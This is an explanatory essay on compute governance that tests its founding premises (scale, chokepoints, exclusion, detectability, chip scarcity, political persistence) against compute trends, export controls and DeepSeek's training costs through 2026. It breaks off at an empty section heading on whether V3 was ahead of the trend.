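# How the founding premises of compute governance fared through 2026

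## The premises and how to test them

Compute governance is the attempt to steer artificial intelligence (AI) through the computing power, or "compute", that AI systems need. Governments do this when they ban the export of certain chips to certain buyers, require developers to report very large computing jobs, or pay for computing time that academic researchers could not otherwise afford.

Researchers at AI companies, universities and think tanks developed the idea in papers between 2018 and 2022. They compared what an AI developer needs (computing power, data, algorithms and skilled people) and judged computing power the easiest for a government to control. Anyone can copy an algorithm in seconds, and a researcher can change employers, but advanced chips are physical objects made in a handful of factories, and the developer of a large model needs thousands of them. That judgment depends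 on several factual beliefs about AI and the chip industry, some of which the researchers defended at length and others they left largely unstated.

### Training, running and counting

Most current AI systems are neural networks. A neural network is, roughly, a very long list of adjustable numbers, called weights, and a recipe for combining them with an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, to produce an output. In training, a computer runs examples through the network, measures how far each output is from the desired one, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, repeating this an enormous number of times. Running the trained network on new inputs is called inference. *Why AI Chips Matter*, a 2020 brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), gives the example of a network that learns from a set of images and can then classify new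 ones.

Researchers measure the computation in both stages by counting additions and multiplications, each of which is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) works through the count for AlexNet, the image-recognition network whose success in 2012 set off the present boom. Its developers ran 1.2 million images through it 90 times. Each time an image went through, producing an output took about 0.75 billion multiply-and-add pairs. Doubling that figure gives the number of single operations, and tripling the result includes the work of adjusting the weights. The total for all the images is just under 5 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations.

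A cruder method gives nearly the same answer from the number of graphics cards (two), the training time (five to six days), and a guess that the cards ran at a third of their rated speed. OpenAI warned that this method can easily be off by a factor of two. Even so, an outsider who knows how many chips ran, and for how long, can use it to estimate the size of a training run without seeing the model.

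Training compute is all the operations used to produce a model, including later rounds of refinement. The summary of Lennart Heim's series *Transformative AI and Compute* (2021) puts training well above inference, in the sense that a single training run takes far more compute than a single use of the finished model. But a developer trains a model once and users may run it millions of times, so inference can take more compute in total. OpenAI estimated in 2018 that most neural-network computing already went into inference.

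### From blueprint to data centre

An AI chip is a processor built to perform many of these operations in parallel. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), a type of chip first developed to draw images on screens. Google designs its own kind, the Tensor Processing Unit. *How AI Chips Are Made*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes how such chips are designed, fabricated and packaged.

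Engineers at a firm such as Nvidia first decide what the chip must do, write an abstract description of its circuits, and use specialised software to turn that description into a physical blueprint. This takes a year or longer for a leading chip. They draw the blueprint for one process node, meaning one generation of manufacturing at one chip factory, or "fab". A node with fewer nanometres in its name packs transistors more densely.

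The fab starts with a thin disc of extremely pure silicon, usually 300 millimetres across. In a process called lithography, machines coat the disc with a light-sensitive chemical and shine ultraviolet light on it through a mask that carries the circuit pattern. Other machines etch away the material that the pattern leaves exposed, and the fab repeats the cycle for each layer, through hundreds of steps. Older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines can print most chips, but a fab needs extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print finer features, to produce chips efficiently at the newest nodes. Small defects ruin chips, so the cost of each working chip depends heavily on the yield, the share of chips that work.

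Leading AI chips carry high-bandwidth memory (HBM), made of stacked memory chips joined by vertical connections, so that the processor spends less time waiting for data. The Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) packages the processor of the H100, Nvidia's most advanced chip of 2024, beside its memory stacks on a shared base. Assemblers then mount the packaged chips on boards, the boards in servers and the servers in racks. A data centre links thousands of these chips into what is in effect a single machine, which uses a lot of electricity. OpenAI reportedly used 25,000 of Nvidia's earlier A100 chips to train GPT-4.

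Because chips differ so much in speed, analysts often convert a mixed stock into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of H100s that would have the same rated performance. A firm with 100,000 chips, each rated at half the speed of an H100, has 50,000 H100e. The unit is convenient but rather rough. According to Heim's summary, performance depends on memory and the links between chips as well as raw arithmetic speed, so two clusters with the same H100e figure may not train a model equally fast.

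### The case for compute

Hwang's *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) made an early version of the governance argument, close to its later form. Hwang argued that a state would struggle to control research, software or specialists, because researchers publish openly, free software tools circulate widely and more people learn the skills each year. He considered hardware production "more centralized, more able to be monitored, and less able to evade" governance. The market was concentrated, with TSMC holding 59 percent of contract chipmaking in 2016 and Nvidia about 73 percent of GPUs in late 2017. He also expected training of the most sophisticated models to stay in a small number of places because of its cost and energy needs, even as inference spread to phones and other devices.

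Hwang warned that the control that hardware offered "may not be permanent", since researchers might find ways to train on fewer examples or to transfer knowledge from one task to another. He added that anxiety about access to chips could speed up such research.

OpenAI's analysis followed two months later and supplied the numbers. Of the three drivers of AI progress (better algorithms, data and compute), OpenAI called compute "unusually quantifiable", and it found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. Within many fields, more compute seemed to bring predictably better performance. OpenAI's choice of measure also shaped much of what came after. It argued for tracking the compute used to train a single model, rather than the speed of one chip or the capacity of the biggest data centre, because this was most likely to correlate with how powerful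 the best models were.

*Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) quickly raised doubts, arguing that experiments growing at such a pace would soon become unaffordable. The research group AI Impacts, citing Carey, expected the trend to reach physical and financial limits within the decade and cautioned against reading it as a sign that dramatically more capable systems would arrive soon. OpenAI itself listed recent results that had needed only modest compute.

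CSET turned a general observation about hardware into a strategy aimed at China, starting with cost. Its 2020 brief estimated that, over a three-year working life, chips made with up-to-date technology are at least 10 times as cost-effective as older ones, and that designs specialised for AI gain a further factor of 10 to 1,000 in training. On this basis *AI Chips*, the longer report behind the brief, estimated that using old or general-purpose chips would cost tens to thousands of times as much. By this reasoning, a country without the best chips could still build AI systems, but at too high a cost to compete.

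Control of the supply chain was also geographically concentrated. Only 8.5 percent of the world's chip-factory capacity could make such chips, and firms from the United States, Taiwan and South Korea controlled nearly all of that capacity. American, Dutch and Japanese firms dominated the supply of chipmaking equipment. *The Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Khan, Mann and Peterson, 2021) examined the industry component by component to find where the United States and its allies had the most leverage.

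Khan and Flynn (2020), in *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips*, put chipmaking equipment at the centre of the plan. They argued that if the United States, Japan and the Netherlands refused to sell it, China would have almost no chance of building advanced chip factories, or of keeping them running, any time soon. China would therefore still depend on other countries for its best chips, and those countries could use export licensing to refuse particular customers and uses. Khan (2021), in *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, paired policies to "protect" this position with others to "promote" it.

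Some in Washington disagreed. *Managing Semiconductor Exports to China*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), described China's dependence as already shrinking, predicted that China would eventually become a chip producer as Japan and Korea had, and warned that overly broad restrictions would hurt the United States more than China.

*Some AI Governance Research Ideas* (Anderljung and Carlier, 2021) brought these ideas together for people worried about advanced AI in general. It lists projects that people at the Centre for the Governance of AI suggested for junior researchers, and the post introducing it explicitly avoids strong claims. Anderljung, who wrote the section on compute, said that compute looks easier to govern than talent, ideas or data because it takes up space, uses energy and comes from a concentrated supply chain. Governing compute would not be enough,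 however, where small amounts can do great harm, where people can spread computing over many untraceable machines, or where the danger comes from a government that makes its own chips. He also noted that American export controls covered certain advanced chips but not renting those same chips through the cloud. One proposal on his list, that rules should become stricter as a developer has more compute, anticipated the compute thresholds in later laws.

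Heim's series followed the same year. In its introduction, Heim attributes modern AI progress mainly to acquiring more compute. He argues for governance on the same grounds as Anderljung: physical space, energy demand and the concentrated supply chain.

Early arguments for compute governance treated energy use as a clue to where large facilities were, since a facility that draws a great deal of power is hard to hide. Hwang also saw energy as one reason training would stay centralised. OpenAI named cost and the physics of chip efficiency as factors that might eventually stop the growth of compute, but thought absolute limits were still far away because the world spent about a trillion dollars a year on hardware. Neither OpenAI's list of limits nor Anderljung's case for compute includes the possibility that a developer with plenty of money and chips might be unable to get the power to run them.

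The vocabulary now used for the subject came later still. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, listed "detectability, excludability and quantifiability" together, alongside supply-chain concentration, and credited Hwang as one of the first to see the significance of compute. These ideas had already appeared across several earlier papers, though not always under those names.

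### The controls of October 2022

Governments had restricted chip sales before. In 2015 the Obama administration restricted sales of advanced processors to Chinese research sites associated with the Tianhe-2 supercomputer, a case Hwang cites. *The Missing Chips* (Bown, 2021) describes how the Trump administration later used export controls rather than financial sanctions to cut off the supply of inputs, especially semiconductors, to Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. Bown thought the approach clumsy because chip production is fragmented and factories outside the United States often make American designs.

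By August 2022, TSMC was making 92 percent of the most advanced chips that American semiconductor companies designed, according to the Stimson Center's *Semiconductors and Taiwan's "Silicon Shield"* (2022). The CHIPS and Science Act, which subsidises chip production in the United States, became law that month. Two months later, the Biden administration issued what the Atlantic Council's *United States–China semiconductor standoff* calls wide-ranging restrictions on exporting chips and the technology for making them to China.

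Those were the two halves of the CSET plan, though the resemblance doesn't prove that the plan influenced the rules. The breadth of the new rules fits the earlier papers less well. Khan and Flynn wrote of "targeted" controls on particular uses and users. Anderljung wanted the United States to use the chip bottleneck sparingly, at least at first, because he saw most of its value in mutual dependence and in the chance to observe where chips went. He also guessed that American policymakers would find restraint very difficult.

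### Seven premises

Taken together, the texts of 2018 to 2021 rest on seven beliefs.

1. More training compute produces more capable AI. OpenAI argued this from data, with the reservation that breakthroughs also come cheaply, and Heim made it the starting point of his series.

2. The compute that matters most is the compute spent in training. OpenAI argued for training compute as the yardstick. That developers would not find a way to buy much more capability at inference was an assumption.

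3. The chokepoints last, a chokepoint being a production step that so few firms or countries control that they can deny it to others. CSET argued this in detail and gave a forecast: concerted limits on technology could keep China from producing state-of-the-art AI chips for at least a decade. Without such action, it wrote, the advantage "may be time-bound".

4. Governments can keep chips from the actors they choose. The summary of Khan and Flynn moves in one step from exclusive control over production to control over who uses the product. The first part they argued. That officials could follow a small and valuable object through resellers and across borders looks more like an assumption, and Anderljung had already seen the gap for rented chips.

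5. Outsiders can detect and measure the large-scale use of compute. Anderljung and Hwang argued this from the physical character of hardware, and OpenAI from the ease of counting operations. Which kinds of monitoring would be feasible in practice Anderljung left as an open research question, and he called the answer crucial.

6. Chips are the scarce input. CSET argued that expensive computation was holding AI back and that the best chips were strategic assets. That electricity would remain available to anyone who could get the chips was an assumption.

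7. Governments will keep using the lever. Hwang expected export controls and trade policy to play a significant role, and the CSET proposals make sense only if allied governments persist for years. This was largely an assumption. Where Anderljung worried about political will, he worried that there would be too much of it.

Premises about a changing industry rarely turn out to be simply true or false, so it helps to decide in advance what would count against them. For each premise, the table lists the observations that would show it holding, weakening or failing by the end of 2026.

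| Premise | Holding | Weakening | Failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale drives capability | The best models keep taking more training compute, and developers with far less stay clearly behind | Developers with far less compute follow the leaders at a shrinking distance | Developers with far less compute match the leaders at the same time |
| Training is what counts | Training compute ranks models about correctly, however long they work on a task | Extra compute at inference, or training on another model's outputs, moves models noticeably up the ranking | Training compute no longer gives a useful idea of what a model can do |
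| Chokepoints last | The same few firms make the best chips and tools, and China cannot replace them | China makes usable AI chips, but worse, dearer or fewer | China makes competitive chips in quantity on its own equipment |
| Exclusion works | Barred buyers obtain few advanced chips by any route | Smuggled or rented chips supply a sizeable share of what barred buyers use | Barred buyers obtain about as much compute as they would without controls |
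| Use is detectable and measurable | Outsiders can find large sites, estimate their capacity and check what runs there | Outsiders can find the sites but cannot tell what the chips are doing | A developer can carry out a training run of the largest size unnoticed |
| Chips are scarce | Builders with power and sites ready wait for chips | Power delays some projects while chips remain short overall | Chips commonly stand idle for want of electricity |
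| Governments persist | Controls stay in force, with enforcement to match | Governments keep the rules but grant wide exceptions or enforce them fitfully | The main governments give the controls up |

CSET's forecast about the chokepoints covers a decade, which ends in 2030 if counted from 2020. China could therefore disprove the forecast by 2026, but a Chinese shortfall at that point would not yet confirm it.

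The premises also affect one another. Anderljung expected broad controls to force China to invest heavily in its own chip industry, and Hwang thought that worry about access to hardware might speed up the development of methods that need less of it. If they were right, governments that restrict compute heavily will lose this leverage sooner, because each new restriction gives those it shuts out another reason to build their own chips or manage with fewer.

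## Compute trends: did AI progress keep depending on scale?

In 2018, OpenAI based its case for the importance of compute on a graph showing that the compute used in the largest training runs had been doubling every 3.4 months. If better performance came with larger runs, the best models should have kept using more compute and become more capable as they did. Checking this requires data on both training compute and capability over time. The compute data consist mostly of outsiders' estimates.

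### Estimating a training run from outside

Much of the evidence here comes from a public database of more than 3,200 AI systems kept by Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute. Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains how it estimates training compute that developers have not reported.

If they know the size of the model and of its training data, they count operations, as OpenAI did for AlexNet. The count comes to about six for each weight, or parameter, and each token (a word or piece of a word) that a language model reads:

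Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Epoch AI estimates that training Llama 3.1-405B, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters, took 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Solving the formula for the amount of training text gives about 15.6 trillion tokens. Some models use only part of the network for each token, and for these the formula includes only the active parameters.

If the researchers know the hardware instead, they use OpenAI's cruder method and multiply the number of chips by training time, rated speed and utilisation (the share of the rated speed that the chips reach in practice). Utilisation is typically 30 to 50 percent in large runs because chips spend time waiting for memory and for each other. OpenAI reported that its image model ImageGPT took about 2,500 days of work by a single V100, an older Nvidia chip rated at 125 trillion operations per second. At 30 percent utilisation,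 that comes to 8.1 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP.

When a developer reveals neither, Epoch sometimes estimates a model's compute from its test scores, using a curve fitted to models whose compute it knows. In a trial on models with known compute, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average and by a factor of 4.6 for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V2. They are useless for testing whether compute produces high scores, because they are based on the assumption that it does, and Epoch advises leaving them out of any such analysis.

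Epoch grades its entries by how wrong they could be. With 90 percent confidence, the best should be within a factor of 3 of the truth, the middle grade within a factor of 10, and the speculative ones within a factor of 31. *Estimation* cites GPT-4 as a speculative entry because its figure relies on second-hand reports. Errors of this size hardly matter to a trend in which compute grows ten-thousandfold, but they matter a lot when comparing two models from the same year.

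### Extending the 2018 trend to Grok 4

The last big point on OpenAI's graph was AlphaGo Zero, the Go-playing program that DeepMind published in October 2017. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, also known as *AI and compute*, put AlphaGo Zero's compute at 300,000 times AlexNet's, or about 1.5 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP.

Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, 93 months later. At one doubling every 3.4 months, compute would have doubled just over 27 times in that period, growing by a factor of about 170 million. If the 2018 trend had held, the largest training run of mid-2025 would have taken about 2.6 × 10<sup>31</sup> FLOP. Epoch estimates that Grok 4, the largest run it knows of, took about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup>. The extended trend overshoots by a factor of 50,000, far more than any error in the estimates could explain.

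The obvious reason is that the growth had become unaffordable, as Carey had predicted. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 cost $490 million. At the same price per operation, a training run that kept to the old trend would have cost some $25 trillion, about 25 times the world's yearly spending on hardware when OpenAI wrote.

The Grok 4 estimate is fairly uncertain. Epoch derived it from xAI's public statements, which Epoch calls vague, and from assumptions about how far xAI scaled up from Grok 3, arriving at 246 million H100-hours. An H100 is usually rated at about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, so the chips would have had to run at 56 percent of their rated speed to reach 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. That percentage is above Epoch's typical range. xAI may have used its chips unusually efficiently, or done some of the work in a faster, less precise number format.

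OpenAI made no forecast for 2025, so it would be unfair to call the overshoot a failed forecast. It thought growth could continue for "several more years" if the economic incentive was strong enough, and that it would be a mistake to be confident that growth would end soon. It also wrote that past trends could not show how long the growth would last. In a later addendum, which found a doubling time of about two years from 1959 to 2012, it said it was very uncertain about the future.

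The graph also made the trend look steeper than it was because it ended with two unusually large training runs, both for DeepMind Go programs. AlphaGo Master used 22 times as much compute as any earlier system, and AlphaGo Zero doubled that within the year. The record then barely moved. By one estimate, GPT-3, released in 2020, used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, and by another, no model passed AlphaGo Zero until August 2021. Between AlphaGo Zero and Grok 4, the compute used in the largest training runs grew slightly less than threefold a year.

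### Growth and spending since 2020

Growth has been faster still since 2020. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since then, with a 90 percent interval of fourfold to sixfold, and has doubled every 5.2 months. "Frontier" here means the models that used the most training compute when they came out, which are not necessarily the most capable ones.

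This series has little recent data. Epoch's overview of its databases includes polling from July 2026 but still lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run. Another fourteen months of fivefold annual growth would have taken the record to about 3 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP by September 2026, but developers have not published the figures needed to tell whether any run reached that size.

Developers achieved this growth by using more chips, buying better ones and running them for longer. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth since 2018 to longer training runs, and estimates that a run of more than about nine months makes no economic sense. It expects leading developers to reach that limit around 2027. After that, compute per run will grow more slowly unless they add chips faster.

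Epoch AI finds that the combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, and that a dollar has bought about 49 percent more chip performance each year since 2023. Together, these figures suggest that spending on AI chips has been rising by roughly two-thirds a year. A single data centre that Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle has a capital cost of about $35 billion. Epoch's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, against $433 million in the whole of 2023. Its compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. These sums presumably include the cost of serving customers, so they are a poor guide to the size of any one training run.

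If the compute used per training run grows fivefold a year while chip sales grow 2.5-fold, runs have to last longer or take up a larger share of the world's chips each year, and neither can go on for very long.

### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

After GPT-4, the best models were no longer necessarily the ones trained with the most compute. In the two and a half years after its release in March 2023, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). If training compute had grown fivefold each year, it would have increased by a factor of more than 50 over that period.

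GPT-5 is the clearest break from the trend toward more training compute. OpenAI had used about a hundred times more compute for each whole-numbered generation of GPT. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* points out that GPT-5 would have needed about 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP to continue that pattern. Epoch concludes that GPT-5 very likely took less compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released six months earlier.

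Developers train language models in two stages. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. Post-training then refines the model, and much of it is now reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and developers reward success. Until 2024, most developers used about a hundred times more compute for pre-training than for post-training. Around September of that year, they found ways to make post-training more worthwhile by teaching models to reason at length before they answer.

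In Epoch's hypothetical example, a developer that used to spend $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training can use the new techniques to get equal performance with only $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training. Epoch says that it estimated this tenfold saving in pre-training from limited data and that the saving varies with the test.

OpenAI could in principle have applied the new techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch thinks OpenAI lacked the time, the training tasks and the spare compute for experiments, while Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch, told Transformer he believed OpenAI regarded GPT-4.5's weakness at coding as "a big disaster".

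Nobody outside OpenAI knows how much training compute either model used. Epoch's list of large models puts GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, three times GPT-4, but Epoch inferred this from test scores. Blogger tmychow's *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* treats it as known that GPT-4.5 used ten times GPT-4's pre-training compute. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* quotes OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, as saying that no single cluster had enough compute for the job and that the team was "aiming for another 10x jump". If the higher figure is right, Epoch's conclusion about GPT-5 is more secure.

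The comparison covers only the final training run. OpenAI's total spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5, counting experiments. Epoch AI later found that final runs account for a minority of research compute at OpenAI and at two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. This matters for policy because a compute threshold applies to the compute used for one model, while a chip shortage limits everything a developer does, including experiments that outsiders never see.

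Epoch predicted that GPT-6 would probably take more training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of the model that began reaching customers in September 2026, credits "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment". That phrase is consistent with the prediction but doesn't specify how much compute OpenAI used.

### Capability rose faster

For the other time series, Epoch combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes the technique, which comes from educational testing and can compare students who sat different exams. A statistical model uses the test results to estimate how capable each AI model is and how hard each test is. The scale sets Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, stresses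 that the method uses no information about dates or compute, so any link between compute and the ECI comes from the test results.

GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023, and the first full reasoning model, OpenAI's o1, scored 143 in December 2024. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* lists GPT-6 Astra at 166 in September 2026, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. The top score has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared, while Epoch AI finds a rate of 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. Epoch AI dates the acceleration to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models came out, so it only roughly coincides with their arrival.

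Capability therefore improved faster while the best models' training compute was growing slowly. The table compares capability and training compute for models whose compute estimates do not depend on test scores.

| Model | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 7.2 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 115 |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 125 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 129 |
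| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 126 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 142 |
| Grok 3 | 4.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 139 |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 147 |

Within Meta's Llama family, models trained with more compute scored higher, though the second increase in compute raised the score much less than the first (the uncertainty ranges of the two larger models overlap). Across developers, more compute did not always mean a higher score. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above Grok 3 with less than a tenth of the compute. Even the top of Epoch's range for the Claude model, 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, is under a quarter of Grok 3's total. Grok 4 scored 8 points higher than Grok 3 with nearly the same estimated compute. xAI indicated that it had pre-trained the two equally, so the gain must have come from something other than more pre-training.

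### Has pre-training slowed, or has scaling moved?

The philosopher Toby Ord thinks the pattern has broken. During pre-training, a model gets feedback on every token it predicts. During reinforcement learning, it may write thousands of tokens and get feedback only on whether its answer was right, so it learns far less from each operation. Ord also attributes much of the recent improvement to models reasoning for longer when people use them. On his account, the gains came quickly because developers were scaling up reinforcement learning from almost nothing, and further gains will become very expensive once it costs as much as pre-training.

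Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, regards reinforcement learning as a further stage of training whose results also improve steadily with compute. He has argued that developers were still early in scaling it up when reasoning models appeared.

Ord and his critics disagree less about pre-training than the headlines suggest. tmychow used Meta's eight text-only Llama 3 models of 2024, which range from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, as a natural experiment. The models came out within eight months of each other, so Meta's methods probably changed little between them and most of the difference in performance should reflect compute. GPT-4.5 falls on or slightly above the trend line through these models, so a tenfold increase in pre-training compute still improved performance about as much as before. Developers turned away from scaling pre-training because post-training offered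 the same improvement for far less money, and some of Ord's critics reject the idea of a break for this reason.

According to one estimate that Epoch cites, developers were increasing the compute for reasoning post-training tenfold every four months. If post-training started at 1% of the pre-training compute budget, it would equal that budget after eight months. Any large increase in post-training after that would greatly increase the total compute needed to train the model. In September 2025, Epoch did not expect this rate of growth to last much more than a year.

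The top ECI score rose 16 points from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, about the same yearly pace as before. If progress depended on the bargain, the ECI should have started to flatten during 2026. This counts against an early slowdown, but Ord worried mainly about cost, and compute spending at the two leading developers was growing three- or fourfold a year over the same period. Amodei would expect steady gains from that growth in spending, but they are also compatible with Ord's view that each further step costs much more than the last.

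### Separating compute from other causes

A graph showing spending and capability rising together is weak evidence that scale drove progress, because almost any two things that grew between 2018 and 2026 will correlate. Causation also runs in both directions, since a company with a better model attracts more customers and investors and can then buy more chips. Companies with the most chips also tend to have the best-paid researchers and the most data, so comparing rich and poor developers doesn't isolate the effect of compute.

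Better methods are the hardest factor to separate from compute. Researchers find them partly by running experiments, and Epoch's figures on final runs suggest that these experiments take a lot of compute. If OpenAI spent billions of dollars on trial runs to find the recipe for GPT-5, then the success of the small final run still depended on large amounts of compute. Crediting everything beyond the final run to "algorithms" therefore understates the role of compute, while counting the company's whole budget overstates it.

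The Llama comparison avoids some of these problems because one company made all the models in a short time, but it covers only pre-training and stops in 2024. Work from 2026 has so far been better at dating changes than at explaining them. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of capability and checked which best predicted held-back results. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which the report attributes to reasoning models. These models differ from their predecessors both in method and in the compute used to post-train and run them, so the attribution doesn't separate the effects of the two.

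A proper test of whether progress depends on scale would need a capable developer whose chip supply stopped growing for reasons unrelated to its skill. OpenAI and Anthropic don't qualify because both have bought more compute every year. The closest experiment is the American export controls imposed on Chinese developers from October 2022.

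## DeepSeek and efficiency: can less compute buy the same capability?

In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, a language model that came close to the best American models on several tests. DeepSeek said training it cost under $6 million. A month later it released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, and Nvidia's shares fell about 17 percent. Investors seem to have concluded that capable AI would need far fewer chips than they had thought. If they were right, denying chips to a developer would achieve much less than the early writers on compute governance had hoped.

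### What the $6 million paid for

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800 chips, according to its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). The H800 is a version of the H100 with slower links between chips, which Nvidia could sell to China until the American government banned those sales in October 2023. DeepSeek used 512 H800s for its reasoning model, R1, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It estimated the training costs of both models by assuming that renting one chip costs $2 an hour.

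| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| R1: preparing training data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1: training | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 2,935,000 | $5,870,000 |

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a first version of R1, by reinforcement learning alone. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, a program checked them, and the training method favoured those that scored above the group's average. Its score on a 2024 mathematics competition for American high-school students rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent in about 198 hours of training. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, written that January, Amodei noted that raising spending on reasoning training from $100,000 to $1 million still produced huge gains, and he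 expected that to end soon.

The table covers only the runs that produced the released models. DeepSeek says V3's total leaves out earlier research and trial runs, and R1's leaves out preparatory experiments with a smaller model on A100 chips. Neither total includes salaries. A rental price also doesn't show the cost of owning the hardware. Amodei cites reports, which he could not confirm, that DeepSeek had 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, worth about $1 billion. At that price per chip, the 2,048 used for V3 would have cost about $41 million to buy, roughly seven times V3's total in the table.

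A company with 50,000 such chips could have done all the work in the table in about two and a half days. The $6 million should therefore be compared with the cost of another company's final training run, not with its budget. Amodei says that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, which makes the gap much smaller than the popular comparison of $6 million with billions suggests.

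### V3 in FLOP

V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, and it read 14.8 trillion tokens. The usual formula gives:

6 × (37 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × (14.8 × 10<sup>12</sup>) ≈ 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP

That is a third of 10<sup>25</sup>, the threshold above which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, and about a thirtieth of 10<sup>26</sup>, the threshold in California's frontier AI law. R1 added only 5 percent to the chip-hours, so it is also well below both.

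DeepSeek's figures hold up reasonably well, though some commentators doubted them. An H800 is rated for 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second in ordinary 16-bit arithmetic. If the chips had run at that rate for all the hours DeepSeek reported for pre-training, they would have performed 9.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. V3 needed 34 percent of that, a utilization rate near the bottom of the normal range for large runs. DeepSeek also did much of the work in a faster number format, so it could have finished in the stated hours without using the chips unusually well. As Amodei points out, outsiders can check the model's size but not the number of training tokens, so that input to the calculation remains unverified.

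### How DeepSeek saved compute

Most of the saving in operations came from a design called mixture-of-experts. An ordinary, or "dense", network uses every parameter to process every token. A mixture-of-experts network divides most of its parameters among many small sub-networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to the few that suit it best. In V3, each token goes through eight of these experts and a part of the network that all tokens share.

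Training Meta's Llama 3.1-405B took 11.5 times as many operations as training DeepSeek's V3. The two models were trained on almost the same amount of text, but Llama is dense and uses eleven times as many parameters per token. A dense model with all of V3's 671 billion parameters would have taken 18 times as many operations as V3, but it would probably also have been a better model, so 18 overstates the reduction in compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) uses an estimate from earlier research that mixture-of-experts only halves the compute needed for equal performance.

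The design also requires the chips to hold all 671 billion parameters in memory, and tokens have to travel between machines to reach their experts. In V3, this communication took about as long as the computation, so DeepSeek's engineers wrote software to do both at once and limited each token to at most four machines. To keep the router from overloading a few experts while others sat idle, they slightly lowered the scores of busy experts and raised those of idle ones after each training step.

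V3 does most of its multiplication with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, which in theory doubles the speed and saves memory. Because 8 bits cover a narrow range of values, one very large number in a group can push the small ones down to zero. DeepSeek scaled the numbers in small groups, added up the results at higher precision and kept the most sensitive parts of the network in the older formats. In trials on two smaller models, the error measure used in training stayed within 0.25 percent of its value with 16-bit arithmetic.

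The remaining large saving is in memory. As a language model writes, it keeps a record of every earlier token to refer back to, and this record grows with the text. V3 uses "multi-head latent attention", which stores a compressed version of the record and reconstructs the details when needed. This mainly makes the finished model cheaper to run. It should also help with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes thousands of long answers at every stage.

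The effect of these techniques depends on the rule. Mixture-of-experts reduces the number of operations, so it moves a model further below a compute threshold. 8-bit arithmetic performs the same number of operations in less time, which helps a developer with few chips but doesn't change whether a model reaches the threshold.

### Was V3 ahead of the trend?

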